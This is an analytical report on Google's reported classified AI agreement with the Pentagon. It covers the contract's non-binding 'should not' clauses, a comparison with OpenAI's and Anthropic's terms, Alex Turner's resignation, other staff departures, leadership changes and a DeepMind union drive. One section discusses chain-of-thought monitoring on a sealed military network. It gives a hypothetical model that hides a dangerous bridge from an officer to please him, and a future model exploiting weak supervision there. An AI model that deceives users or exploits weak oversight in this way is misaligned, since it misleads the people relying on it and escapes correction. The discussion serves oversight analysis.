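Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. Its reported terms come from The Information, a technology news site that first reported the deal overnight on 27–28 April. The site relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

The evidence that the deal exists is stronger. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg, and another source said the two sides signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google's spokesperson said the company had amended an existing Pentagon contract from November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google's public statement on surveillance and weapons also closely matches one of the leaked clauses, which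 suggests that The Information's source had seen the real text, though perhaps not all of it.

### The reported clauses

The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". This is the "all lawful use" standard, possibly slightly broader, because a government purpose need not be military. This phrase alone wouldn't prevent the Pentagon from running a task for an immigration agency, though another part of the contract might.

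Google and the Pentagon also agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". The clause includes "target selection", so it covers software that draws up target lists as well as the weapons that fire at those targets.

The oversight condition seems to apply to both uses. If so, the clause discourages mass surveillance of Americans only when it lacks appropriate oversight. An intelligence officer who used a model to search purchased location data for people at anti-war marches, and then checked the results, could argue that the check was appropriate oversight.

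The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. This is not strange in itself, since a company that sells trucks to an army doesn't decide where the army drives them, and Amodei also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But if Google objects to a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, it can't stop that use by pointing out that the system "should not" be used that way.

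Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A filter is software that checks requests or answers and blocks those its developer considers dangerous. The press has only paraphrased this clause, so it is unclear whether Google may refuse.

There are good reasons to adjust filters for a military customer. A commercial model might refuse to explain how a detonator works, which a bomb disposal team needs to know. Turner's Framework would also have let the company change what its model refuses to do, but the company would have needed the Review Body's approval to weaken the software that monitors for violations. This approval was the Review Body's only binding power. Google's reported terms contain no such exception for monitoring software.

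### Why "should not" may bind nobody

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out on X that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not". In his view, it "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", Transformer reported. Contracts normally use "shall" or "will" for a duty and "should" for a preference.

"Not intended for" is no stronger, because it only describes the product's purpose. If a ladder is labeled "not intended for use as a bridge," someone who lays it across a stream has ignored the manufacturer's advice but hasn't broken a promise. If the Pentagon used Gemini for mass surveillance, Google could claim a breach of contract only by identifying a promise the Pentagon had broken, and on Bullock's reading this clause doesn't contain one.

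Even if a court treated "should not" as a promise, Google would have to show that human oversight had not been "appropriate". Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center said the phrase doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require one either.

People who want meaningful oversight disagree about how much is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", because an operator with less time "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function" (Axios). Turner wanted an independent judgment about each attack but set no minimum time. Google's clause lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate, which could be as little as two seconds.

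Google might also have no quick remedy. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier typically has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later, usually in money. If Google signed an "Other Transaction" agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. Neither side has disclosed which kind of agreement it is.

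The clause may still have some effect. Google's managers could cite it in a private complaint, and an official who wanted to stay on good terms with Google might follow it voluntarily. A judge might also use it to interpret another, ambiguous part of the contract. Bullock and Toh commented on extracts, so a definition or remedy elsewhere in the contract could change their conclusions. But based on the available wording, Turner is right that the clause is not a binding restriction.

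### Are Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's?

Turner argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google accepted even weaker restrictions than OpenAI did. The table below compares the two agreements with Anthropic's red lines, which the Pentagon rejected, and with the Framework, which Google never adopted. The OpenAI terms come from the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes parts of the contract and describes some other protections.

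| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, by its own account | Anthropic's position | Turner's Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes | Most military uses outside its two red lines | Uses that comply with both Standards |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | The AI won't independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare | A person must judge each attack that endangers people |
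| Surveillance of Americans | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance | No individual analysis without a judge's approval |
| People abroad | No reported protection | No comparable ban in the published extracts | Not covered by the red line on surveillance | No untargeted profiling, with an exception for armed conflict |
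| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Anthropic supplied a separate version of Claude | The company can adjust refusals but must protect its monitoring |
| Company's view of use | Not disclosed; Turner guesses none | OpenAI runs its own checks and has cleared staff involved | None | Monitoring wherever targeting or profiling is possible |
| Company's response to misuse | No veto over lawful operations; other remedies unknown | It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms | It could not shut down a delivered model | It can suspend service within 72 hours |

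The surveillance terms support Turner's claim. OpenAI's contract uses the words "shall not", and since March it has covered personal data that the government buys. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. No similar exclusion has been reported in Google's contract.

The comparison is closer on autonomous weapons. OpenAI got a firm promise that the Pentagon would follow existing human-control rules. Google got a statement of preference that goes somewhat further, because it mentions target selection and doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control. Neither would necessarily rule out the radar-hunting drone.

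OpenAI also says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the restrictions by rewriting its own directive. This would be an advantage over an agreement that allows whatever is lawful at the time. However, in the published clauses, only the reference to Directive 3000.09 includes the date of a particular version. Tillipman notes that outsiders can't assess how this protection works without the full agreement.

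Google's agreement differs most from OpenAI's in how it treats safety filters. Suppose an officer asks a model to pick out hostile Americans from purchased phone records, and a filter blocks the request. OpenAI says it could leave the filter in place, and could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Under Google's agreement, the officer's superiors could decide that the search was lawful and ask Google to adjust the filter. According to Bullock, the contract appears to oblige Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use.

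OpenAI might not keep its discretion in a serious disagreement either. Tillipman asks whether the safety filters or the "all lawful" permission would prevail if they conflicted. Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would expect the permission to prevail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also said to them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," which resembles the reported no-veto clause in Google's contract.

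OpenAI chose which clauses of its contract to publish and had an obvious reason to choose the reassuring ones. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof of OpenAI's claims. The public clauses of Google's contract came from an anonymous source, who may have picked the most troubling ones.

Turner's claim is nevertheless probably correct, because of the filters and the surveillance terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon agreed, Google could have had those protections two months later by asking for them, but nobody has disclosed whether Google asked.

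### Google's defence and the May agreements

Google's spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It called providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" a responsible way to help. The spokesperson also said the deal involved no custom work or model development, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* (2026).

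The point about commercial models has some merit. Google supplied tools specifically for analysing drone footage under Project Maven, whereas Gemini is a product that banks and schools can buy too. But the design of such a general product doesn't limit what a customer does with it, so the terms of use matter more. Google's claim that it does no custom work also seems to conflict with its duty to adjust filters for one customer, unless Google means only that it won't build or train a special model.

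The claim that the terms are industry-standard is fair for "all lawful use", which OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. Turner replies that Google helped make it standard by signing. He is partly right, since the refusal of a company as large as Google would have left a conspicuous gap, but the Pentagon had other suppliers before Google signed.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It named seven in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), so some reports count only seven. DW noted that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of their dispute over safety restrictions. The Google agreement in the announcement is probably the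 one signed four days earlier, although neither Google nor the Pentagon has explained how the two are related.

In its official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon wrote that the companies would provide resources for its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle classified work. It wanted the technology to help combine data, understand situations and support the decisions of people in combat, and it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. In a report that Turner's essay quotes, Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the agreements a statement by the biggest technology companies that they supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases".

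The eight companies don't all supply the same thing, so their contracts may differ considerably despite the shared standard. For example, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing infrastructure, while the startup Reflection makes open models, which customers can usually run and modify without the developer's help. The Pentagon's release contains no contract clauses or prices. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The public can't tell whether Google negotiated better protections than the leaked clauses suggest.

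### Can Google see how the Pentagon uses Gemini?

Google emphasises that it provides API access. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. When a business uses Gemini this way, its requests normally travel to Google's computers, where Google can scan them for forbidden uses. Turner says managers repeatedly used the phrase "API access" to reassure employees, and he considers it misleading.

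Turner doubts that an officer on a secret mission would send the details to an ordinary Google data centre. He guesses that Google delivers servers to a secure government site, and the Pentagon's computers send requests to the copy of Gemini on those servers. This would still be API access, but no request would leave the site. He notes that Impact Level 6 systems must be isolated from commercial cloud infrastructure.

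Turner's inference about the location is plausible, but some Google employees could still have access to a network sealed off from Google's ordinary systems. OpenAI, for example, plans to use staff with security clearances. Google could in principle do something similar, particularly as its spokesperson mentioned access "on Google infrastructure", which might mean Google's own servers inside a government site. No public report describes cleared Google staff monitoring this work, and Google has not cited any such staff in its defence.

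Even if Google saw a troubling request, it could not veto a lawful operation. Monitoring would mainly help Google decide whether to complain or whether to renew the contract.

### The drone-swarm contest

On 28 April, as news of the classified agreement spread, Bloomberg reported that Google had left the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, Google's spokesperson instead said the company wanted to concentrate on work "where our models are most effective".

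Turner takes the withdrawal as evidence that Google's ethics review could stop at least some projects. But under the classified agreement, the Pentagon doesn't have to submit each use for approval. Turner argues that executives who would object to a particular use might therefore never get to decide whether to allow it.

Google's contract doesn't clearly rule out using Gemini to turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for twenty drones, since the commander could count as appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon would face technical obstacles, because drones can lose contact with a server and may need software designed for them. The agreement may allow a use much like the one Google had declined to develop, though it doesn't give the Pentagon everything Google would have built for the contest.

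Leaving the contest also didn't clearly align Google with Anthropic, which had submitted its own proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A company can oppose weapons that choose their own targets and still be willing to help a human operator direct drones. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, a defence software company, were among the others that advanced beyond the first round.

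### What Anthropic doesn't know about Minab

A missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, the first day of American operations in the war. Amnesty International found that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated the strike and concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

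American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that runs Claude and other AI tools. The system proposes targets, ranks them and helps match them with weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people could have worked at once, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on each target.

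In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei what part Claude had played in the school strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he answered, explaining that Anthropic had no access. He still thought the military had respected Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. As The Next Web points out, he could not know this if he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He may have meant that the Pentagon's usual procedure requires a human decision, but that wouldn't show that somebody properly considered this target.

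Anthropic also relied on Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platforms and cloud services that made Claude available on classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). Those companies may have been able to see things that Anthropic couldn't, but nobody has shown that they know what happened at Minab either.

Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, The Next Web reported. According to Amnesty International USA, the Pentagon had still not released its investigation when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he published it.

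Turner argues that Google would probably learn even less about a similar strike, since it has shown less interest than Anthropic in transparency about its contracts. The comparison isn't exact, because Google may have a more direct role in running its own model. But Minab is good evidence that a company can negotiate firm red lines and still be unable to tell whether its customer followed them.

### Who would read the model's reasoning?

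Turner also worries about what Gemini itself might do on a sealed network. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. Researchers can inspect it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. For example, a model planning supply routes might write in its reasoning that it won't mention a dangerous bridge because the officer rejected the last plan that mentioned one. The officer would see only the finished plan, but a trained reader or another program might notice the deception in the reasoning.

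Turner acknowledges that a model's chain of thought is not a perfectly accurate account of how it reaches its answer, but he considers it very informative. He thinks any credible argument by Google DeepMind that an advanced model is safe would depend heavily on monitoring the chain of thought. Google's safety staff couldn't do this on a classified network with no connection to the company. Turner doesn't want Google's engineers to read military secrets, but he worries that, by default, the military would have nobody with the right training to do the monitoring instead.

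Turner thinks such a network would be an attractive place for a future model with harmful aims to act, because supervision would be weak and the model would have access to powerful officials and important infrastructure. This part of his worry depends on how likely models are to develop such aims, which researchers dispute. But a model that only hides mistakes to please its users could also do serious damage in a military headquarters, so there is a case for monitoring even if one doubts that models will develop harmful aims.

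The Pentagon could solve much of this without sending anything to Google. It could train its own staff, or run a second model inside the same network to check the first one's reasoning. Turner hopes the Pentagon will develop this expertise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI. OpenAI says safety and alignment researchers with clearances will join its classified work. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has said publicly who, if anyone, does this for Gemini.

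## Why did Turner resign, and what followed at Google?

### Turner's reasons

Turner's first reason for leaving was the contract. At the start of *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Google had handed over its AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass AI spying, and that he couldn't stay "in good conscience" after that. "Without restrictions" is a simplification, because the leaked terms mention both uses. Later in the essay, he objects more precisely that the "should not" wording isn't binding.

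He also thought Google had gone back on its word. He opened his thread on X, which he reprinted in his newsletter, TurnTrout, by saying he resigned because Google DeepMind "broke its founding promise", meaning the condition on military use that Hassabis described when discussing the 2014 sale. On his last day, he made a related complaint in the internal discussion channel about Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed about Google's AI Principles. Turner says many colleagues expressed their disappointment.

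The last reason he gives is more personal. After Google signed, he couldn't work anymore. "My brain said 'no,'" he writes. The next time he went to the office, he felt as if he were visiting his old high school, a place that had once mattered a great deal to him but where he no longer belonged.

Turner had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realised that Google would probably sign the deal and began to wonder whether he could do better safety work elsewhere. He thinks he would have stayed "a few more months" without the deal. This suggests that the signing hastened a departure that was already fairly likely, though Kanchwala took it to mean that Turner had no earlier plan to leave. Because Turner was already expecting the deal when he began to think about leaving, his wider doubts about Google are hard to separate from his objection to this contract.

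Turner didn't leave for a competitor. He says he didn't approach any other laboratory, and that he turned down OpenAI's safety team when it approached him. In July he was unemployed. He points out that people who leave a top AI laboratory often go straight to another and usually get a large bonus. He gave up his salary without getting one, which makes it more credible that he left over the deal.

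### The public statements in July

Turner publicly explained his resignation five weeks after his last day. The essay's reading time is listed as 54 minutes on his website, so most people probably read a shorter account, such as the thread or his article for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. In the article, Turner concludes that society can't rely on people with ethical motives to stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. The essay contains much more about individuals than the article does, including long passages on Stuart Russell and IASEAI.

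Other writers picked up the story, though it's harder to tell how many people read it. The July commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discussed it alongside Hassabis's proposal for a US government standards body to govern the leading AI companies. The commentary called Turner's story "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this wouldn't happen. John Horgan, a science journalist, also cited Turner in a review of *The Odyssey*.

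Some later accounts changed the details. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD entry, the contract allows military use "without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance". The summary leaves out the reported clause on both subjects. Kanchwala's article describes the approach from OpenAI's safety team as "offers from rival AI labs".

LessWrong comments on *Why I left Google DeepMind* were mostly admiring. A moderator hesitated before putting the essay on the front page because it seemed partly intended to put social pressure on people, and a reader replied that leaving it off would have been an outrage. A commenter who had worked at Google from 2013 to 2017 found the outcome "structurally very predictable". Another thought Turner's expectations had been almost naive, but was surprised that he had got as far as a lunch with Dean and an answer from Hassabis.

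One commenter suggested that Google might be better off signing such a deal and then complying slowly and badly, because the administration would have less reason to punish the company and the Pentagon would get less use out of the AI. A reply pointed out that Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters on request and has no veto, and that none of the executives responsible seems to want to stall. The reply is persuasive about the contract but less conclusive about the executives, because a company deliberately doing poor work for the Pentagon would hide it.

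Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the essay. This is common when an employee resigns, and a detailed response would have drawn attention to a contract that Google had barely discussed with its own staff. Turner's account of events inside the company has therefore gone largely uncontested, though that doesn't confirm it.

### The other resignations

When Turner published the essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Android security director René Mayrhofer, who announced his resignation in June. Mayrhofer wrote that he was a pacifist and had long ago decided not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare", as quoted in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*. He considered strictly defensive action somewhat different.

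AskFuzz's *Google director quits over military AI contract* reports that Mayrhofer said he would serve his notice period through August but immediately stop any work on AI systems that the agreement might cover. He added that he could afford to leave because he was a tenured academic, and that many of his colleagues depended on Google financially.

Mayrhofer's objection goes further than Turner's. Under Turner's Framework, Google could have helped an army choose targets for an invasion, as long as a person properly judged each attack. Mayrhofer would presumably have refused to work on that too. Better contract terms could have met much of Turner's objection, but they would have had to rule out any use in offensive war to meet Mayrhofer's.

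Sofia Liguori, the research engineer in London, had broader objections to Google's work. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI to route power through electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle reports that she began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, a Google contract that supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. In the spring, according to IBTimes UK, she told Bloomberg that Google had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, but that "it's all left very broad".

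Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to do more good than harm. She thought racing to deploy AI agents in today's society was "a terrible idea". Turner had kept working on Gemini's safety until the deal, and his proposals assume that Google will go on building and selling such models. A contract that included both of his Standards would not have addressed most of Liguori's complaints.

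Andreas Kirsch's position is closer to Turner's. Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal publicly in the spring but did not resign until early October. In a footnote to his July essay, Turner called him a current employee and noted that he had independently reached the same conclusion about governance in his essay "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes.

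EconoTimes also mentions a May 2025 announcement in which Google Cloud said customers could use Gemini at Impact Level 6 and at the Top Secret level. Google also said it was authorised to supply an "air-gapped" appliance, a machine with no outside connection, for Impact Level 6 work. This supports Turner's guess that the Pentagon runs Gemini on equipment cut off from Google, although the announcement predates the classified agreement and doesn't show which equipment the Pentagon chose.

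The BBC reported that other staff had also left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Four people have explained their departures under their own names: Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori. The true number may be higher, since people who fear retaliation or want another job in the industry have good reasons to leave quietly. About a dozen employees resigned over Project Maven in 2018, when Google was a much smaller company.

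### The departures of Dean and Hassabis from their posts

On 5 August, 100 days after signing the agreement, Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. They were the two executives Turner had most wanted to act. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

Dean left with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, the company aims to automate scientific research with software that proposes experiments, runs them, evaluates the results and repeats this thousands of times. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Axios reported that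 Dean told the *New York Times* the founders might make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. According to a WIRED article that Turner quotes, the founders wanted the fun and freedom of a startup.

None of these reasons concerns the Pentagon, and no public evidence ties Dean's departure to the deal. Turner acknowledges this in the note he added to his essay that day, though he welcomed the departure and regards it as honouring the 2018 pledge. (If Dean left for other reasons, it's debatable whether he was honouring anything.)

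In Field (2026), *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, a Verge article, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog nonprofit, said the deal may have contributed to both moves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whom many AI researchers read, thought Dean's exit could be related to it. Neither cited inside information. Dean probably disliked the agreement, given his public statements on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but people who dislike something their employer does often leave for other reasons.

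The terms of Dean's departure are slight evidence that he did not leave in protest. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing, and the two companies plan to do research together. Someone who left over Google's choice of customers might not want to become a business partner of Google Cloud. But a founder who needs Google's money and computers has good reason not to mention a grievance, so we can infer little from Dean's silence about the Pentagon.

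The explanations for Hassabis's move are better documented. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains memos to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, who both said that Hassabis would concentrate on the larger questions about AGI. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company and that the two had long been discussing such a role. Hassabis thought AGI was close and wanted time to influence what happens next. He would also do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. He wrote that Kavukcuoglu and others had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while", which fits the reports that he had already stepped back from daily management.

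The announcements were meant to reassure people, but the press reported less flattering reasons for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competitors. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) also points to problems with products and morale. A source in the AI industry told Field that the change was a sign of Hassabis's "loss of influence". On this view, Google wanted a manager who would release products faster, while Hassabis cared more about long-term research. Google did not attribute the change to delays.

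Either account is more convincing than the idea that Hassabis moved because of the Pentagon. He had announced and defended the revised AI Principles, and he has not publicly opposed the agreement. The deal may still have played a small, indirect part. It had upset many employees, and some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. But Axios didn't say what had caused the low morale, and researchers had other reasons to be unhappy, since the laboratory was falling behind its competitors.

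For employees who oppose military work, losing Dean probably matters more than the change in Hassabis's title. An anonymous Google employee told Field that Dean had been one of the few powerful people there willing to speak out on moral issues. Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai as a senior vice president. Some DeepMind staff saw the lower title as a further loss of the laboratory's independence.

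### Google's policy since the resignation

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Google had changed the contract, its AI Principles or its procedure for reviewing military work. When the BBC asked about the resignations in October, Google said it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles. That reply doesn't address Turner's complaint, because the principles no longer contain the bans he wanted Google to keep.

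Turner's own theory implied this, because he thought Google would give way only to a few people who were very hard to replace, and he didn't count himself among them. He also resigned after Google had signed the deal, so giving way would have meant reopening it with the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for holding out.

The later resignations can't be credited to Turner either. Mayrhofer announced his before Turner's essay appeared, Liguori had stopped working in April, and Kirsch had reached his conclusions independently. Reading the essay may have made it easier for Kirsch or Liguori to resign, but neither is known to have said so.

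Turner did change how much outsiders know. Before July, the public didn't know that Hassabis had referred a detailed alternative to two senior policy staff, or that managers had spent March assuring an employee that Google wouldn't sign. Journalists have used his account. When Dean left, Field quoted Turner's article on how valuable Dean was to Google and how awkward his support for Anthropic must have been. Turner also published the Framework in a form that other companies can adopt, though none is known to have done so.

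The essay may also have made Google DeepMind less attractive to recruits. An anonymous commenter on LessWrong, a young computer engineer, wrote that working there had been a long-held dream "till now". That is only one comment, and Google's salaries and computing power mean the laboratory will not run short of applicants. But Turner's account could influence where the small group of safety researchers who choose between laboratories partly on ethical grounds decide to work.

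### The union campaign in London

Staff in Britain have continued to press Google since Turner left, in a campaign that began before his essay and doesn't depend on him. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Fortune reported in a headline that day that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise, but this was not the formal ballot that could oblige Google to recognise the unions. Staff were still trying to obtain that ballot in November.

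Employees, the unions and Google met to discuss voluntary recognition but reached no agreement. John Chadfield, the Communication Workers Union's national officer for technology, said that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Google replied that it had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, and had acted in good faith from the start.

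Ten days earlier, Google had opened its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London, to recruiters from a different union, Prospect. A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, so the move did not really reflect a change in Google's attitude to unions.

In early December, the organisers expected a vote soon. The unions would represent 1,200 employees according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), or roughly 1,000 according to WIRED. The organisers hope more than half of them will take part. Two employees told Steinhorn that much of the original motivation was the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, and one had joined out of concern about AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments, including the US government.

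The union wants a collective agreement that lets employees refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as automated killing or surveillance. Turner's Framework had a similar provision, but employees could use it only after executives had overruled the Review Body, which Google never created. The union's version would let employees act on their own judgment without waiting for a committee.

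Winning the ballot wouldn't by itself secure this right. When a union gains recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, British law has traditionally required the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Google could therefore recognise the unions and still decline to discuss military contracts. The staff would then have to persuade it by other means, such as a strike or a refusal to work on Gemini.

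## Is Turner's criticism of Dean, Hassabis and Russell fair?

Turner aims most of his criticism at people he had expected to be on his side. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he writes that with Hegseth "you at least know what you're getting", but that he feels "uniquely disappointed" in senior AI researchers who talk about ethics and then don't act. He says the most about Dean, Hassabis and Russell, who all signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

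Turner's criticism is well supported when it concerns promises made in public, especially the promise by Russell's association, IASEAI, to poll its members, but less so when he infers from the contract what Dean said to Pichai. No public reply to him from Dean, Hassabis, Russell or IASEAI has surfaced, so his is the only account of the private conversations.

### What the pledge requires of a signer

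The signers promised not to take part in or support these weapons, but they didn't say how indirect support could be and still count. It is also unclear which weapons the pledge covers. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) defines them as weapons that can find and kill somebody without a human making or authorising the decision. The Pentagon could argue that a commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars has authorised whatever it hits in the search area. The pledge's own text, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention", which fits that drone fairly well.

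Turner's argument depends on what Google knew about its customer. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said on a podcast that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomous systems, SecurityWeek reported. Turner adds that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. Google agreed to supply this customer with its best models and gave up any veto over lawful uses. One could object that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons isn't the same as supporting them. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Google would have little defence if its models were used in such weapons, because it gave up its veto to a customer that talks openly about wanting them.

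The case for the signers who stayed is that Gemini is a general product, and almost any general advance in AI has military uses. A researcher who publishes a better way to recognise objects in video also helps weapons designers, since any air force can read the paper. If that counts as support, a large share of the 2,400 people who signed in 2018 were breaking the pledge as they signed it. Google was also still working on Project Maven that July, and neither Dean nor Hassabis resigned over it. (Maven's software analysed footage and left the attacks to people, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

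Google's conduct also helps their case somewhat. In its coverage of the classified deal, The Next Web reported that the company had left the drone-swarm contest. A Google spokesperson repeated that AI shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon.

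Selling differs from publishing, though, because a seller chooses the customer and the terms. Google also reportedly has to help adjust its safety filters on request. If Gemini refused to pick targets for a weapon that fires on its own, and Google's engineers removed that refusal at the Pentagon's request, they would be supporting an autonomous weapon in any ordinary sense of "supporting". Even without such a request, the contract creates a serious risk that Google will support such weapons, possibly without finding out. Taking that risk is close enough to breaching the pledge that a signer ought to say something about it, even if it is not clearly a breach.

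Turner asks for little more than this. He gives signers three honest options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. The first is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the arguments above suggest that a signer could have made a respectable attempt at it. Neither Dean nor Hassabis appears to have tried, and neither does DeepMind, which signed as an organisation and so had only the first two options.

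### Did Dean threaten to leave?

Dean did the most in public of the three. He backed both of Anthropic's red lines on X hours after Hegseth gave the company its deadline, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*. That month he also called mass surveillance unconstitutional and warned of its "chilling effect on freedom of expression", as quoted in *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*. In March he signed the brief supporting Anthropic. Turner credits him for this and notes that no other Google executive acted publicly.

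Turner wanted him to go further and tell Pichai he would leave if Google signed. Turner infers from the lack of binding terms that he never did.

How much we can infer from the contract depends on how likely such a threat was to work. Suppose we would have put the chance that Dean made the threat at 50% before seeing the contract, and that without the threat there was a 10% chance that Google would refuse the deal or win binding terms. If the threat would have raised that chance to 80%, the contract Google signed lowers the probability that Dean made the threat from 50% to about 18%. If the threat would have raised it to only 30%, the probability falls only to about 44%.

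Turner clearly believes something like the higher figure, since he thinks Dean's departure could have left Gemini "in shambles". Pichai's attempts in the summer to keep Dean suggest that Google valued him highly. But in August Google let him go, invested in his company and carried on. In April Pichai also had to consider what the Pentagon might do to Google if it refused, and he had just watched Hegseth try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. A threat from one executive, even Dean, could well have failed.

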